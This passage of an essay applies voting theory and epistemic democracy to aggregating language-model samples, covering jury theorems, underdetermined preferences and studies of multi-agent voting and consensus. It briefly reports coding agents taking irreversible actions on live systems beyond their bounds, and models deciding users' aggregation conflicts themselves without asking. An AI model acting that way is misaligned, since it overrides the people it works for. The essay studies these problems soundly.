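- There is an independent standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice, that doesn't depend on current opinion or on the result of the vote.
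- Votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard, and not personal preferences.
- People adjust their beliefs as they decide, partly in light of what others believe.

This reply means that cycles alone don't refute the epistemic view. If votes only express preferences and there is no correct answer, a majority cycle leaves no popular will to report. If votes are estimates of a correct answer, a cycle means that at least one majority verdict is wrong, as it did when the agent ranked patches by running time.

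The reply works only if there is a standard for voters to estimate. Cohen's standard consisted of equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Someone who rejects these principles could agree with Cohen about how voting works and still deny that a majority had found the right answer. According to Schwartzberg, Cohen was already beginning to doubt that democracy was mainly a way of pooling opinions about such a standard.

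### Interests and judgments

In 1977 Sen similarly distinguished combining people's interests from combining their judgments, and argued that Arrow's framework is inadequate for interests. The framework uses each person's ranking of the options but doesn't compare how much different people gain or lose.

Suppose three people are sharing a cake and each wants as much as possible. A proposal to take half of the hungriest person's slice and divide it between the other two would pass by two votes to one. The votes accurately reflect everyone's interests, but not how badly each person needs the cake. If the three were judging which of two cakes contains more sugar, how well each of them could taste sugar would matter instead of how hungry they were.

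An election can mix the two kinds of vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a presidential election could be about who would best promote the public good or about who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. If some voters answer one question and the rest answer the other, the total is not a reliable answer to either. Prompts can be ambiguous in the same way. "Which aim is best?" could be a request for a model's own ranking or for a prediction of what the company's customers would choose. A survey could check the prediction but not the ranking.

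Many political questions that look factual also depend on what the policy is for. In an example from Schwartzberg, legislators might ask which welfare bill would most reduce poverty, or which would most reduce fraud. Both questions have factual answers, but they don't settle how much reducing poverty matters compared with reducing fraud. Schwartzberg suggests that much democratic argument may be over goals like these.

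### Why not toss a coin?

A fair procedure can justify a result even when no result was correct beforehand. The winner of a raffle, for example, deserves the prize because the draw was fair. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude such cases from their jury theorems, which require the right answer to be independent of the votes.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) argues that fairness can't be the whole case for democracy. Tossing a coin between two proposals is also fair, because all citizens have the same zero chance of changing the result. It would also save the cost of campaigns and elections. Yet hardly anyone would accept it, which Estlund suggests is because people expect voters' views to be at least somewhat more intelligent than a coin toss.

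Someone who defends fair procedures could answer that deciding by coin flip disrespects citizens because it ignores what they think, even if none of their opinions is correct. Schwartzberg's proposal, *judgment democracy*, is close to this. Citizens still vote according to their judgments, and the system respects those judgments without assuming an independent standard of correctness.

Respect, like fairness, is a weak reason to poll samples of one model. Polling them about values makes sense only if the answer the model tends to give is better than a random choice by some standard, such as what the company wants.

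Estlund's own theory, *epistemic proceduralism*, holds that, within limits, a democratic law can have authority even when the majority is mistaken. The procedure only has to do better than random and not much worse than undemocratic alternatives, and the case for it has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. But Estlund doesn't use Condorcet's theorem, which he calls "too shaky a basis", to show that democracy meets these conditions.

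### What the jury theorem would require

Accepting that there are moral truths does not require an elaborate theory. Estlund means only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a society could even construct moral facts, as long as it has done so before the vote. There may be no such facts about matters of taste.

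But even if moral truths exist, a majority is likely to find them only if voters are competent and their errors are independent enough. The vote count doesn't show whether they are competent. As in Goodin's example of the 60–40 split, if a large electorate divides 51 to 49 on whether a law is just, its voters' average chance of being right could be 0.51 or 0.49. The majority is probably right in the first case and probably wrong in the second.

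Shared prejudice could easily make voters more likely to be wrong than right on a contested moral question. It also makes their errors correlated, as do a common language, concepts and sources of information. In a society where almost everyone learned from childhood that slavery was acceptable, asking more people whether to abolish it would have made the wrong verdict more likely.

Researchers can measure a model's competence at school mathematics by comparing its answers with a key. To measure its competence on contested values the same way, they would first need to know the right answers. *Does this democracy work?* (Williams, 2025) compares this problem to one that early chemists faced. To know the temperature of water, they needed an accurate thermometer, but to check the thermometer, they needed to know the temperature. Similarly, to infer from the reliability of a vote that a decision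 was just, people must first show that such votes are reliable, which seems to require knowing which decisions were just.

One attempt to escape this circle judges votes by economic growth. William Berger and Adam Sales analysed survey data on US presidential elections since 1980 and concluded that voters had usually chosen the better candidate for growth. In their model, the popular vote would have gone the other way in at least five elections if voters had judged the economy at random. Williams objects that the better candidate for growth isn't always the better candidate overall. The study provides evidence that voters were competent on a factual question, but it can't show how much growth should count against other aims.

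### Could a partial answer key be enough?

Estlund proposes judging systems of government partly by six "primary bads" that anyone with a reasonable view would want to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. There are exceptions, such as wars of self-defence. Estlund chose these disasters because they are important, varied, few enough to study and widely recognised as bad. If a system avoids them, that is some reason to expect it to do well on other matters too, just as a teacher with only half of an answer key can still learn something about a student.

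Developers could test language models on clear moral cases in the same way. A model that often approved of genocide or of torturing people for fun would fail, and developers would not need an elaborate theory of ethics to mark its answers.

Williams objects that people disagree about what belongs on Estlund's list. Some would add deaths from suicide and drug overdoses, while others would count only the worst wars. This disagreement isn't a serious problem for the clear cases, because people who disagree about whether the Iraq War belongs on the list can still agree that a government that commits genocide has failed.

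Williams's other, more damaging objection is that voters may take special care to avoid famine and war because they have so much to lose, and do much worse on less dramatic questions. Language models could show the same gap, but because their training text probably contains far more agreement that genocide is wrong than agreement about euthanasia. In the earlier example with competences of 0.99 and 0.49, a test made up of the easy questions would give an excellent score without measuring performance on the questions where voting does harm.

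The judgment of well-informed people could extend the key to harder cases. Williams favours a gradual approach modelled on the history of the thermometer. Scientists first used the boiling point of water as a fixed point, later discovered that it varied, and switched to the temperature of steam. They improved the instrument and the standard together, without starting from a perfect standard. People evaluating democracy could likewise use research on the voting process to revise their views about which decisions were right, and research on the decisions to revise their views about the process.

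This approach can expose mistakes, especially about facts. But Williams accepts that it aims for judgments that fit together, and List distinguishes this coherence from correspondence to the truth. Choosing the experts is also a problem. Estlund argues that even a group of educated voters that matched the population in race and class might share some other, unidentified bias. Estlund's objection is to giving educated people extra votes, but it applies equally to using their opinions as an answer key.

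A partial key therefore helps identify bad judges, but a good score on clear cases is only weak evidence of competence on contested ones. Stronger evidence would require cases that resemble the contested ones but have known answers, and these are hard to find for questions of value.

### Agreement without a correct answer

If nobody can check the answers to a question, the votes might still show whether it has a correct one. One might expect voters to agree when it does and disagree when it doesn't.

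Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested how models behave when no answer can be correct. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to several models in place of a question, and told them to choose A, B, C or D.

They measured agreement between pairs of models with *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would pick the same letter if their choices were independent but each model still used each letter as often as it did overall. Kappa is 0 when they agree only that often and 1 when they always agree. It reached 0.35 for some pairs. For two models that used all four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean picking the same letter about 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

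A shared tendency to answer A can't explain this, because kappa corrects for it. The models must have been responding to something in the individual strings. They may sometimes have copied a letter from the string. If the strings were drawn evenly from all printable keyboard characters, about three-quarters would contain at least one capital A, B, C or D.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to biases that the models share. Whatever the cause, the models didn't agree because they knew a correct answer, so agreement above chance doesn't show that one exists. The experiment doesn't show how much of the models' agreement on real questions has the same cause. When models agree that Paris is the capital of France, shared knowledge is a much better explanation than shared bias.

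Near-unanimity can even be a reason for suspicion. In 2004 Goodin and Estlund suggested judging an election by its pattern of votes. If 98% of voters choose one side, either their average competence is about 0.98 or 0.02 or, more plausibly, they influenced one another. If the votes divide along racial lines, people were probably voting for their group's interests. Williams considers such signs too imprecise to show whether the influence was strong enough to change the result. They are still less useful for a language model, because its quick answers hardly vary even when they are correct.

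Other signals in the votes have the same weakness. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at knowing whether their own answers were right. They also tried reversing the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer with more votes than predicted. The reversed rule was right 80% of the time on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam but did no better than chance on the other sets, and nobody could have known when to reverse it without the answer keys.

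### Disagreement with a correct answer

Disagreement is also an unreliable sign that a question has no correct answer. Chawla and colleagues estimated that four of their seven models had more than two orderings of American cities by population, although a census can settle the order. They estimated only one ordering for moral dilemmas in Gemma 4. Classifying questions by how much the votes vary would therefore treat city populations as a matter of taste in those four models and moral dilemmas as a matter of fact in Gemma 4.

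The same caution applies to disagreement among people. Democracies have different laws on euthanasia and drugs. This may be because there is no moral truth about these issues, because some countries are mistaken, or because the right policy depends on local conditions.

A more detailed statistical analysis wouldn't solve the problem. If a model answers yes with probability 7/9, nine samples are equally likely to split seven to two whether "yes" is a correct statement about a patch or an arbitrary preference for one paint colour. With rankings, researchers can look for a central order with random errors around it, but a fashion or a shared prejudice could produce the same pattern. A good fit to some model of error is weak evidence that a correct answer exists, because Conitzer and Sandholm showed that every voting rule gives the best estimate under some such model if votes need not be independent.

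### Evidence from outside the votes

Checking whether a majority is right requires evidence other than more votes. That evidence can be the later outcome for a forecast, a proof for a mathematical claim, or a test for a program. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recommend giving models access to documents, tools or human feedback, or training separate models to check answers against externally labelled evidence.

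They also suggest using models that learned from different data or for different purposes. If a question is already known to have a correct answer, agreement among such models would be better evidence that their answer is right, because they would be less likely to share mistakes. But agreement wouldn't show that a question has a correct answer, since voters with very different backgrounds can happen to like the same thing.

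A stated goal can turn part of a question of value into a question of fact. Schwartzberg describes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which a law succeeds if it reduces pollution to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. Once citizens have decided what is acceptable, inspectors can measure the pollution and accountants can add up the cost. Citizens have to settle the goal before they vote on how to achieve it, because if they choose it afterwards to fit the winning option, that option will always count as a success.

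Even a clear goal only lets us judge whether an option serves that goal. If the company tells the software agent that protecting customers' data matters most, security work is the right choice by that standard, as long as it would protect the data. Whether the company should care more about data protection than about a faster shop is still a question of value. That question may have a correct answer, but more samples wouldn't show whether it does.

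## Which of an AI agent's decisions have a correct answer?

Many decisions that look like matters of taste have a correct answer once someone has specified the agent's goal. The table sorts the software agent's decisions by what could show a choice was wrong.

| Kind of decision | Example | What could show that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable result | Does the patch pass the tests? | Running the tests |
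| Forecast | Will customers report double charges next month? | Next month's reports |
| Best means to a fixed goal | Which change would make product pages load fastest? | Timing each change |
| What the principal wants | Would the company accept a slower checkout that is safer? | The company's answer |
| Trade-off that the instructions leave open | Speed, security or readability? | Nothing, until someone sets a goal |
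| Conflict between people's interests | Should the home page suit regular customers or new ones? | Nothing, until someone decides how to weigh their interests |

When a result can be checked, checking it is better than voting on it. If code fails its tests or a proof checker rejects a proof, it doesn't matter that nine samples predicted success. Voting is more useful when the check is slow or incomplete, or when a task has many small steps, like the million-move puzzle described earlier.

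Forecasts have correct answers, but these become known too late to guide the decision. A developer can still use the answers to score the agent's forecasts and find out whether voting improves them.

Which option best achieves a fixed goal is a question of fact, even if it sounds like a request for an opinion. For example, if a company only wants its pages to load quickly and one change speeds them up more than the others, "Which of these changes should we make?" has a correct answer. List likewise holds that a group can get a decision right when the aim is to maximise an independent objective.

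What the principal wants is also a fact, though one about someone else. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can discover such facts. Each agent gets a vague request for software and can question a simulated user. The best of six models had an overall success rate of 38.2%. That score depends on programming as well as on finding out what the user wants. GPT-5.5, for example, recovered more of the requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall. In a benchmark like this, the full requirements exist before the agent asks about them. But a real company may not have decided how to settle a trade-off, and then there is no fact for the agent to discover.

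Unless there are moral truths, open trade-offs and conflicts of interest have no correct answer until someone fixes a goal.

### What instructions leave open

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) uses a trade-off much like the software agent's. In one experiment, agents work on the code of a payment service. Some have instructions to make it faster by reusing a stored login check, and others to repeat the check before every sensitive operation. Either instruction settles the trade-off, and anyone can then read the code to see whether the agent complied.

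If a company tells an AI agent to "make payments faster", that instruction doesn't determine whether the agent should skip a repeated check. Skipping it saves time, but the company hasn't said whether it would accept that. Taking more samples can't supply the missing information, because every sample is based on the same instruction.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction *underspecified* when it lacks the context an agent needs to act with confidence, leaving the correct operation, its object or its scope unstated. It notes that agents from several companies have already taken irreversible actions on live systems that overstepped their bounds. An agent can often avoid such actions by asking, but in the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. That figure alone doesn't show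 they ask too rarely, since many turns may need no question. A better test is whether models notice when they don't have enough information to answer.

### Answers that the stated preferences don't determine

Suppose someone ranks four films A, B, C, D, from best to worst. We can tell from the ranking that this person would rather have A and C than B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But we can't tell whether they would rather have A and D or B and C. That depends on whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, and a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps.

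Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on both determined and undetermined questions. They generated rankings at random, mostly of 50 to 200 items, and asked each model 30 questions of each type. On undetermined questions, a response counted as correct only if it recognised that there was no answer.

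When the ranking settled which of two bundles was better, the models were always right in 11 of 12 combinations of model and type of ranking, and right 85% of the time in the other. When the ranking did not settle this, they recognised it at most 20% of the time, and in 7 of the 12 combinations they never did. They chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item at least 80% of the time. They did this even when the other bundle was much larger, in some cases with more than 20 lower-ranked items against one.

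The models rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues also tried counting an answer as correct if it stated its assumption, and no model scored above 23%.

Sampling noise doesn't explain these errors. Two of the models let users change the temperature, and neither recognised any of 60 undetermined comparisons at temperature 1 or 0. A vote would therefore make things worse in one respect, because nine samples that all apply the same unstated rule would look like strong evidence of what the person wants.

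Better prompts and tools gave mixed results. Hosseini and colleagues added "not enough information" to the models' answer options. In one task, the models had to work out a preference between two items from a long list of pairwise comparisons. With the extra option, Claude went from recognising almost none of the pairs that the list left undetermined to recognising nearly all of them. But its accuracy on pairs with a definite answer fell from 100% to 33%, because it chose "not enough information" too often. When the models could write and run programs, long rankings no longer caused mistakes. The models still got every undetermined bundle comparison wrong, because they wrote their assumption into the program.

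A definite answer can still be reasonable, because the person may well prefer one of the bundles without having said so, and someone who asks an assistant for a recommendation may want its best guess. But choosing the bundle with the favourite item, whatever else is on offer, is often a poor guess. The four models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The software agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the company ranks security first, then speed, then readability. The agent can't tell from this ranking whether to spend its six hours on a trivial security improvement or on a large gain in both speed and readability. An agent that always put the top-ranked aim first would choose the trivial improvement.

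### Who decides how to combine two people's wishes?

An agent that serves several people can know exactly what each of them wants and still face a decision with no correct answer. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives an example in which two people rate five options from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
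| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but the first person would hardly like it. Option D has the highest minimum rating, so it is best for whoever is less satisfied. Choosing the highest total and choosing the highest minimum are both well-established rules, and the ratings don't show which one to use.

Du built 1,000 sets of ratings at random and another 1,000 from real people's film ratings. In 600 sets of each kind, the two rules picked different options. Du gave every set to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus under three conditions, for 18,000 responses in all. In the first condition, Du simply asked for a joint recommendation. In the second, the users kept the choice of rule for themselves and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different options. In the third, the users let the model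 choose a rule and asked it to explain its approach. The table shows the results for the sets where the two rules disagreed.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended a single option** | | | |
| Nobody said who should choose the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Users kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Users left it to the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
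| **Picked the highest total when free to choose** | | | |
| Random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The near-perfect results in the second and third conditions mainly show that the models follow instructions, since the prompts almost told them what to do. The first condition is more informative because it lacked such instructions, and there the models nearly always settled the conflict themselves instead of asking which approach the users preferred.

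The models could apply the rules, since they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to use. When they chose the rule themselves, different models favoured different rules, so the users' choice of model could decide whose wishes prevailed.

Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. A majority vote over many samples would reduce this variation, but it would also make each model apply its usual rule more consistently, which doesn't help users who would have chosen a different one.

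The models' behaviour when users kept the choice of rule is a better pattern to copy. In almost every case, they set out which option each rule would lead to and asked the users to decide. When both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases.

### Facts and values in the same decision

The French Constituent Assembly of 1789, mentioned at the start, shows what can happen when a decision mixes a question of fact with a question of preference. List takes the example from the political theorist Jon Elster. The Assembly had three groups of roughly equal size, and in simplified terms they held these views:

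| | Is a stable regime desirable? | Would two chambers make it stable? | Should there be two chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionaries | no | yes | no |
| Moderates | yes | yes | yes |
| Radicals | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This is the discursive dilemma, with a value judgment as one of the premises. The reactionaries and the radicals disagreed about both premises, but both opposed a second chamber. The Assembly voted only on whether to have a second chamber, so it rejected the idea.

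Under the *premise-based procedure*, a group votes on each premise and then deduces the decision. The Assembly would have accepted that stability was desirable and that two chambers would bring it, so it would have adopted two chambers. List calls voting only on the final question the *conclusion-based procedure*.

It can make sense to adopt a plan that two-thirds of the members opposed. If two chambers really would have made the regime stable, the radicals, who wanted stability, opposed the plan only because they were wrong about its effects. If they had known the truth, they would have joined the moderates and given the plan a two-thirds majority. But if two chambers would not have made the regime stable, the procedure would have imposed a plan based on a mistake, so its result is only as good as the group's judgment of the facts.

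The jury theorem can support that judgment, but it supports the majority's view that stability is desirable only if values have correct answers. Elster describes the members as having preferences about stability and beliefs about its causes. So the vote on stability was a way to settle what the Assembly wanted, and members had a claim to take part whether or not they were good judges of anything.

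### How accurate is the premise-based procedure?

When all the premises are factual, we can compare the two procedures by how often they reach the correct decision. In the earlier example, a patch is fit for release if it stops the double charges and leaves refunds working. Each sample judges the two conditions independently and is right about each with probability 0.6. The table shows how often each procedure gets the release decision right.

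| Samples | Patch meets both conditions: vote on the release | Patch meets both conditions: vote on the premises | Patch fails one condition: vote on the release | Patch fails one condition: vote on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 76% | 76% |
| 9 | 19% | 54% | 96% | 80% |
| 25 | 7% | 72% | over 99% | 87% |
| 101 | under 1% | 96% | over 99% | 98% |

The premise-based procedure judges a good patch correctly when both majorities are right. With nine samples, each majority is right 73% of the time, so both are right about 54% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). If a patch fails one condition, the procedure misjudges it only when the majority is right about the condition that holds and wrong about the other, which happens about 20% of the time (0.73 × 0.27).

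Voting directly on the release stops more bad patches than the premise-based procedure, but only because it rejects nearly everything. A company that would much rather delay a good patch than release a bad one might prefer direct voting when there are few samples. With 101 samples, the premise-based procedure stops almost as many bad patches and also releases most of the good ones.

The comparison also depends on what counts as success. List cites work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz that distinguishes reaching the right decision from reaching it for the right reasons. If a patch breaks refunds but the samples reject it on the mistaken premise that it leaves the double charges in place, the decision is right for the wrong reason. The premise-based procedure is always at least as good at reaching the right decision for the right reasons. This matters for an agent that will use its reasons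 to decide what to repair next.

As before, these figures assume no link between a sample's two judgments. A strong link would bring the procedures' results closer together.

Splitting up a decision also lets a group give each premise to whoever judges it best. In List's example, twenty people with competence 0.6 reach a correct majority on a premise 75.5% of the time. If ten of them specialise in that premise and their competence rises to 0.7, those ten reach a correct majority 85.0% of the time. A developer could similarly send security questions to one set of models and questions about speed to another. How much this would help depends on whether the specialised models make different mistakes.

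### What the procedure costs

Whoever chooses the premises can influence the decision. If a developer lists only the double charges and the refunds as conditions for release, the procedure will approve a patch that meets both but crashes the gift-card page. A direct vote by the samples on the release might reject the patch because of the crash.

The procedure also gives voters a reason to misreport their views. The reactionaries could have stopped the second chamber by falsely claiming that it would not stabilise the regime, and the radicals by falsely claiming that they did not want stability. As with the Borda count, this incentive matters more for agents of competing companies than for samples of one model, unless the model can infer that its answer on one premise will decide an outcome it tends to avoid.

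A group can get consistent verdicts without giving priority to the premises by accepting a statement only if more than two-thirds of the voters do. With premises and a conclusion linked as in the French example, this rules out a contradiction, but it often leaves questions undecided. If competence is 0.6, the share of correct votes in a large group will be close to 60%, so the group will almost never accept a true premise. An agent could run a test or ask someone when a vote falls short of the threshold. But if a model's quick answers hardly vary, passing the threshold would be very weak evidence that they are correct.

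### How should the agent use its six hours?

The software agent can apply the premise-based procedure to the choice between speed, security and readability by separating each option's effects from how much those effects matter. The effects are matters of fact. The agent can measure some of them, such as loading times, and estimate others by combining many samples or, better, several models. How much each effect matters is a question of preference, so the company should decide the weights.

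Suppose the agent's estimates for the next year are as follows:

- Faster pages would bring in $4,000 more profit.
- The security work would lower the chance of a data breach by two percentage points. A breach would cost the company $100,000 and its customers another $200,000.
- More readable code would save 50 hours of the developers' time, at $60 an hour.

A single stated objective can provide all the weights at once. The table gives the value of each option under two such objectives.

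| Option | Only the company's money counts | Customers' losses count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Security | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Readability | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Speed is the correct choice if the company wants to maximise its own profit, and security is correct if it cares just as much about its customers' money. The estimates are the same in both columns, and improving them would not show which column to use. A vote on the whole decision would hide this, since some samples might choose speed because they ignored the customers and others because they underestimated the risk of a breach.

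The split also shows whether the agent needs to ask anything. Readability ranks below speed under both objectives, so the agent can drop it. If security had ranked first under both, the agent could have proceeded without asking. Instead, it needs to ask only whether the company counts customers' losses, a much easier question than how to rank three aims in the abstract.

If the company has given no weights or objective, and the choice matters, the agent should ask before it spends the six hours. If nobody is available to answer, it can choose something easy to undo and say what it assumed. It could still pick an option in that case by voting or by following a single sample, but neither would show what the company would have said.

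Some systems leave the weights to the models as well. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of decisions in healthcare operations, draws on a method by Vahidnia in which several copies of a language model act as experts and propose weights for the criteria. The procedure removes outliers and moves the remaining weights toward their average until a standard measure of agreement stops changing, so the final agreement is largely a product of the procedure. It would be good evidence about a hospital's priorities only if the models' first proposals were, which can be tested by comparing those proposals with the hospital's own answers.

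### Voting or consensus?

Agents that discuss a question can end by voting or keep talking until enough of them agree on one answer. Tillmann notes that papers on the subject don't always distinguish clearly between the two. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared them directly. Three copies of the open model Llama 3 8B took on different expert roles and discussed each question. The study changed only the decision procedure, testing four kinds of voting and three levels of required agreement.

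The table shows average scores. The voting column leaves out approval voting, in which an agent can vote for any number of answers. The agents often approved every answer, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision.

| Benchmark | One model, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
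| GPQA (science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits questions of knowledge, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and that voting suits reasoning, where it led by 13.2. Almost all of voting's advantage in reasoning comes from two benchmarks, since the two procedures tied on StrategyQA. Even on SQuAD, consensus did better on the questions the text didn't answer.

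A later experiment doesn't fit this division. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked models 264 yes-or-no questions about whether a legal statement follows from articles of Japanese law, which is a matter of reasoning. They again used three agents with different roles.

| Model | Vote of three samples, no discussion | Discussion, then a vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
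| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Here consensus did better with the two larger models, and voting did better with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weaker models adopt another model's wrong answer too easily. The pattern is tentative, because the gaps between voting and consensus are only two to four points and some results varied by about three points between runs. For two of the four models, a simple vote without discussion did better than either kind of discussion.

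Both experiments found that longer discussion before a vote tended to lower accuracy, while adding agents tended to raise it. *Debate or Vote* offers an explanation. In its mathematical model, discussion on average neither raises nor lowers an agent's belief in the correct answer, so talking alone doesn't make the group more accurate. The paper also found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate across seven benchmarks.

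All of these tasks, including the murder mysteries, have correct answers. The results can help a developer choose a procedure for deciding whether a patch works. But they don't show whether agents should vote or seek consensus on how to use the six hours, a decision with no correct answer.

### Votes on open-ended choices

Some researchers have extended voting to outputs that rarely match word for word, such as summaries. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes methods that ask a model to pick the most consistent response, or that measure how similar the responses are in meaning. These methods find a typical response. A typical summary probably avoids odd mistakes that appear in only one sample, but a reader who wants a short summary may still prefer an atypical one.

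In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different parties to an ethical dilemma looked for a course of action they could all accept. Their success rate depended heavily on the procedure. When three agents debated for three rounds and chose from a fixed list of actions, only 6% of debates ended in full agreement. When a moderator drafted a compromise, at least two of the three agents accepted its general direction every time, but each demanded a different change. The moderator then combined the changes into one proposal and made the agents accept or reject it. All three accepted in 78 of 82 debates (95.1%).

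The final proposals may have been better, since they included nearly all the changes the agents had asked for. But agreement rose from 6% to 95.1% on the same kind of question, so high agreement can't by itself show that a dilemma was easy or that its solution was right. It may show only that the procedure left the agents little room to object.

Discussion can also change the verdict. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more willing than a single model to approve of breaking a moral rule to get a better outcome. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show whether the change was an improvement.

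*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses human agreement as the answer key for moral questions. It takes a majority vote among agents on 100 everyday moral cases, chosen because more than 45 people had judged each one and almost all of them agreed. This turns a question of value into a factual question about what most people would say, which an agent that acts for the public may need to know. But the selection leaves out the cases that divide people, where an agent would most need to know whose judgment to follow.
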